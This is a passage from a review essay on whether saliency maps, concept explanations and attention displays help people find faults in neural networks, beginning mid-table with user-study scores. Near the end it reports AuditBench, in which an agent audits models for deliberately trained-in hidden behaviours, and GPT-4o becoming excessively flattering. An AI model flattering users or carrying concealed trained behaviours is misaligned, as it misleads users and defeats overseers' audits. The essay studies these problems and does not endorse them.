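| Raw gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Covering parts of the image | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
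| CRAFT, full | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

People shown Grad-CAM explanations predicted 82% of the husky network's answers, compared with 62% for people shown no explanation. SmoothGrad and covering parts of the image also helped significantly. On the leaves, only the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly. No attribution method helped on the foxes. Differences between conditions accounted for 8.9% of the variation in scores for huskies and wolves, which Colin and colleagues call a medium effect, and 4.2% for the leaves, which they call a small one.

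The best method probably depended on the size of the visual cue the model relied on. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, so they suit a cue like a snowy background better than the veins of a leaf. The raw gradient shows fine detail but marks a large background only as scattered dots.

The husky result is much more encouraging than the 52% accuracy of the workers who read saliency maps in the TCAV paper. It also shows that people can discover a false cue for themselves. The conditions were favourable, because the snow was visible in the pictures the participants studied and they could see the network's mistakes. The engineer Adebayo and colleagues describe has a harder task if none of the inspected x-rays has a tag.

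### Where and what

Colin and colleagues investigated why the maps failed on the foxes and found that a lack of faithfulness, as measured by deletion tests, was not the reason. Across the two tasks where maps helped, some methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. Researchers who choose a method by its deletion score may therefore choose one that helps people little. This fits with Basu and Chakraborty's study, which detected no link between plausibility and faithfulness.

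Colin and colleagues favour the answer that a heatmap shows which parts of an image the network used, but not which features of those parts mattered. For example, a map that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether their size, shape or colour mattered. Consistent with this, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes were more alike, and the foxes' regions were very alike. But this pattern is based on three tasks, and the fox task differs from the others in many ways.

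CRAFT shows examples of what the network responds to, so it should have helped with the foxes if the only problem was missing information about "what". But people who used it were right 52% of the time, compared with 60% for people without an explanation. Its concepts may have been too coarse to capture the difference, or the network's errors may not follow a rule that anyone can learn from 15 examples.

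On huskies and wolves, the full version of CRAFT raised accuracy to 94%. Concepts alone scored 1.38, close to Grad-CAM's 1.34, so most of the full version's lead over Grad-CAM came from combining concepts with their locations. On the leaves, CRAFT's lead over the raw gradient was negligible.

Fel and colleagues did not randomly assign people to see concepts or heatmaps. They took the attribution scores from the earlier study and recruited new people only for the concept methods, with 22 to 32 in each condition. They also required less experience of online tasks than the earlier study had. These differences could easily explain a gap of 0.02, but probably not all of CRAFT's lead on huskies and wolves.

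### Attention displays

No comparable test exists for attention. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by type of study, with help from a transformer. The display highlighted words according to the last layer's attention, averaged over its heads, using background colour, text brightness or a bar under each word. A control version had no highlights.

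The experts' average ratings of the highlights peaked at about 3 out of 5 and were often closer to 2. They rated the model's predicted probability above 4. They preferred background colour to bars, although people can judge the length of a bar more precisely. These ratings and preferences reflect how helpful the display seemed. The study had no planted fault to find, and the classifier was highly accurate, so the experts had few errors to catch. Averaging over the last layer's heads may also hide what individual heads could have shown.

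Recent work on concepts has a similar gap, since Elisha and colleagues tested only whether people could recognise ConEx's concepts.

None of these studies showed the same people gradient maps, attention maps and concept explanations of the same faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues' experiment came closest. It randomly assigned people to SmoothGrad or TCAV but left out attention.

### Replacing the human user

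Several recent studies have tested explanations with a program instead of people. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to the training data of a network that recognises emotions in speech. One attribution method located the coughs in new recordings with an AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. In the example shown, the method also gave the cough some importance for a network trained without the added coughs. This may be correct, since that network could have reacted to an unfamiliar sound, but a listener could mistake the reaction for the planted fault.

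Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, try to find a classifier's faults without first suspecting a particular one. They extract the segments of sound that explain the classifier's decisions, have audio-language models describe them, and use another language model to find recurring themes. They found, for example, that a classifier used laughter to predict applause. The method looks for patterns across many explanations, which a person inspecting one map at a time could easily miss. It still requires recordings in which the false cue occurs.

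For text classifiers, *ConSim* (Poché and colleagues, 2025) automates a test much like Colin and colleagues'. A language model is given examples of a classifier's predictions, with or without concept explanations, and then has to predict the classifier's answers to new texts. This makes it easy to compare many methods. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language model can bypass the explanation by working out the likely answer from the text alone. A good score is then weak evidence that the concepts would help a person.

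In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied faults that arose naturally in language models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30. They collected many such experiments and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. The agent always saw the original conversation, and in some conditions it could also consult sparse autoencoder features or one of two tools that describe activations in words.

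None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions. The result was the same with agents built on models from three companies, and after an overnight search for better prompts and settings. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour but almost never connected them. One tool's outputs explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues let the agent read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment itself. The result is therefore not evidence against steering, which works by changing activations.

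In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent looked for behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into language models. Sparse autoencoders helped it little. Some other tools that work on activations helped with some of the models, but the agent did best with tools that generated many varied prompts and showed it the replies. Sometimes a tool produced the right evidence and the agent failed to make good use of it, much as people overlook what a heatmap contains. These results don't show how a human expert would do with the same tools.

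### Failed users and improved models

Chaszczewicz doubts that saliency or attention can serve as a general-purpose explanation, and points to a survey in which clinicians saw explainability as a way to justify their decisions. This use is especially risky because a doctor who wants a justification has little reason to look for a fault. Adebayo and colleagues call for methods designed to detect false cues, which may be quite different from current ones.

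In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies that interpretability has already improved models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used their own attribution method to find an image classifier that beat the best existing ones. The discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model. Researchers also improved vision transformers with register tokens, extra positions where the network can store information it would otherwise put in image patches.

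These examples show that looking inside a network can be worthwhile, but they don't answer the criticism from the user studies. The researchers could test what a picture suggested by changing the network, retraining it and measuring whether it improved, so a misleading picture would only have wasted an experiment. A doctor or auditor who gets a reassuring but misleading map may have no such check. The examples are also successes picked afterwards, with no comparison group of engineers who worked without the visualisations. Potts counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability too, which makes it harder to credit any particular method.

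Potts is more sceptical about safety and says that the field has no clear success there yet. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering, people noticed from its replies, and the company fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the instructions given to the model. As far as the public knows, nobody detected the problem beforehand by analysing the model's activations. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it fail. Potts would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because such tests are likely to become less reliable as the stakes rise.
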